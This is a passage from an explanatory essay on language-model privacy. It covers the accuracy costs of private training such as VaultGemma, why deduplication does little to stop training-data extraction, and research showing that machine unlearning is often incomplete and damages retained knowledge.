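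An average can obscure all of this. If 8s were as rare in use as in training, a 20-point loss in accuracy on them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The errors of point-function locks such as SARLock are hard to see in an average for the same reason.

But a privately trained model has no correct key to restore the lost accuracy, so its errors fall on legitimate users who ask about something rare or belong to a small group. It also makes far more errors than a point-function lock, because the many rare cases in the long tail together make up a large share of what people ask. VaultGemma's scores on school science show that its loss of accuracy isn't confined to rare cases.

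### Removing duplicates and unlearning

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so developers often remove duplicates. This should have little effect on accuracy, because one copy of each text remains. It would also strengthen a guarantee like VaultGemma's, which weakens each time a text is repeated.

Removing duplicates from the training data has done little on its own to prevent extraction. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They extracted about 1.28 million different 50-token sequences from the version trained with duplicates and 1.31 million from the version trained without them. They attribute this to a removal method too coarse to catch many of the repeated passages.

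Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget chosen material without retraining it from scratch. The forgetting is often incomplete. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that knowledge that seemed forgotten in single-question tests often came back over a conversation. A model may also be able to infer a forgotten fact from related facts it retains, according to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). *SoK* (2026) reports that someone with access to the weights can restore the information by making modest changes to them.

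Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that existing tests miss both this damage and incomplete forgetting, because they use too few ways of asking about the forgotten facts and cover too little of what should remain. Published scores may therefore make unlearning look more thorough and less harmful than it is.

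Some of the damage to a model's other abilities is avoidable. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) first weaken the unwanted knowledge, then train the model to answer other questions as it did before, while checking that the unwanted knowledge doesn't return. For the same amount of forgetting, their method preserved more of the model's other abilities than the alternatives did. But they can only check for forgetting with the tests they have, and Pan and Wang found that stronger unlearning often made a model's behaviour more rigid without truly erasing the knowledge.
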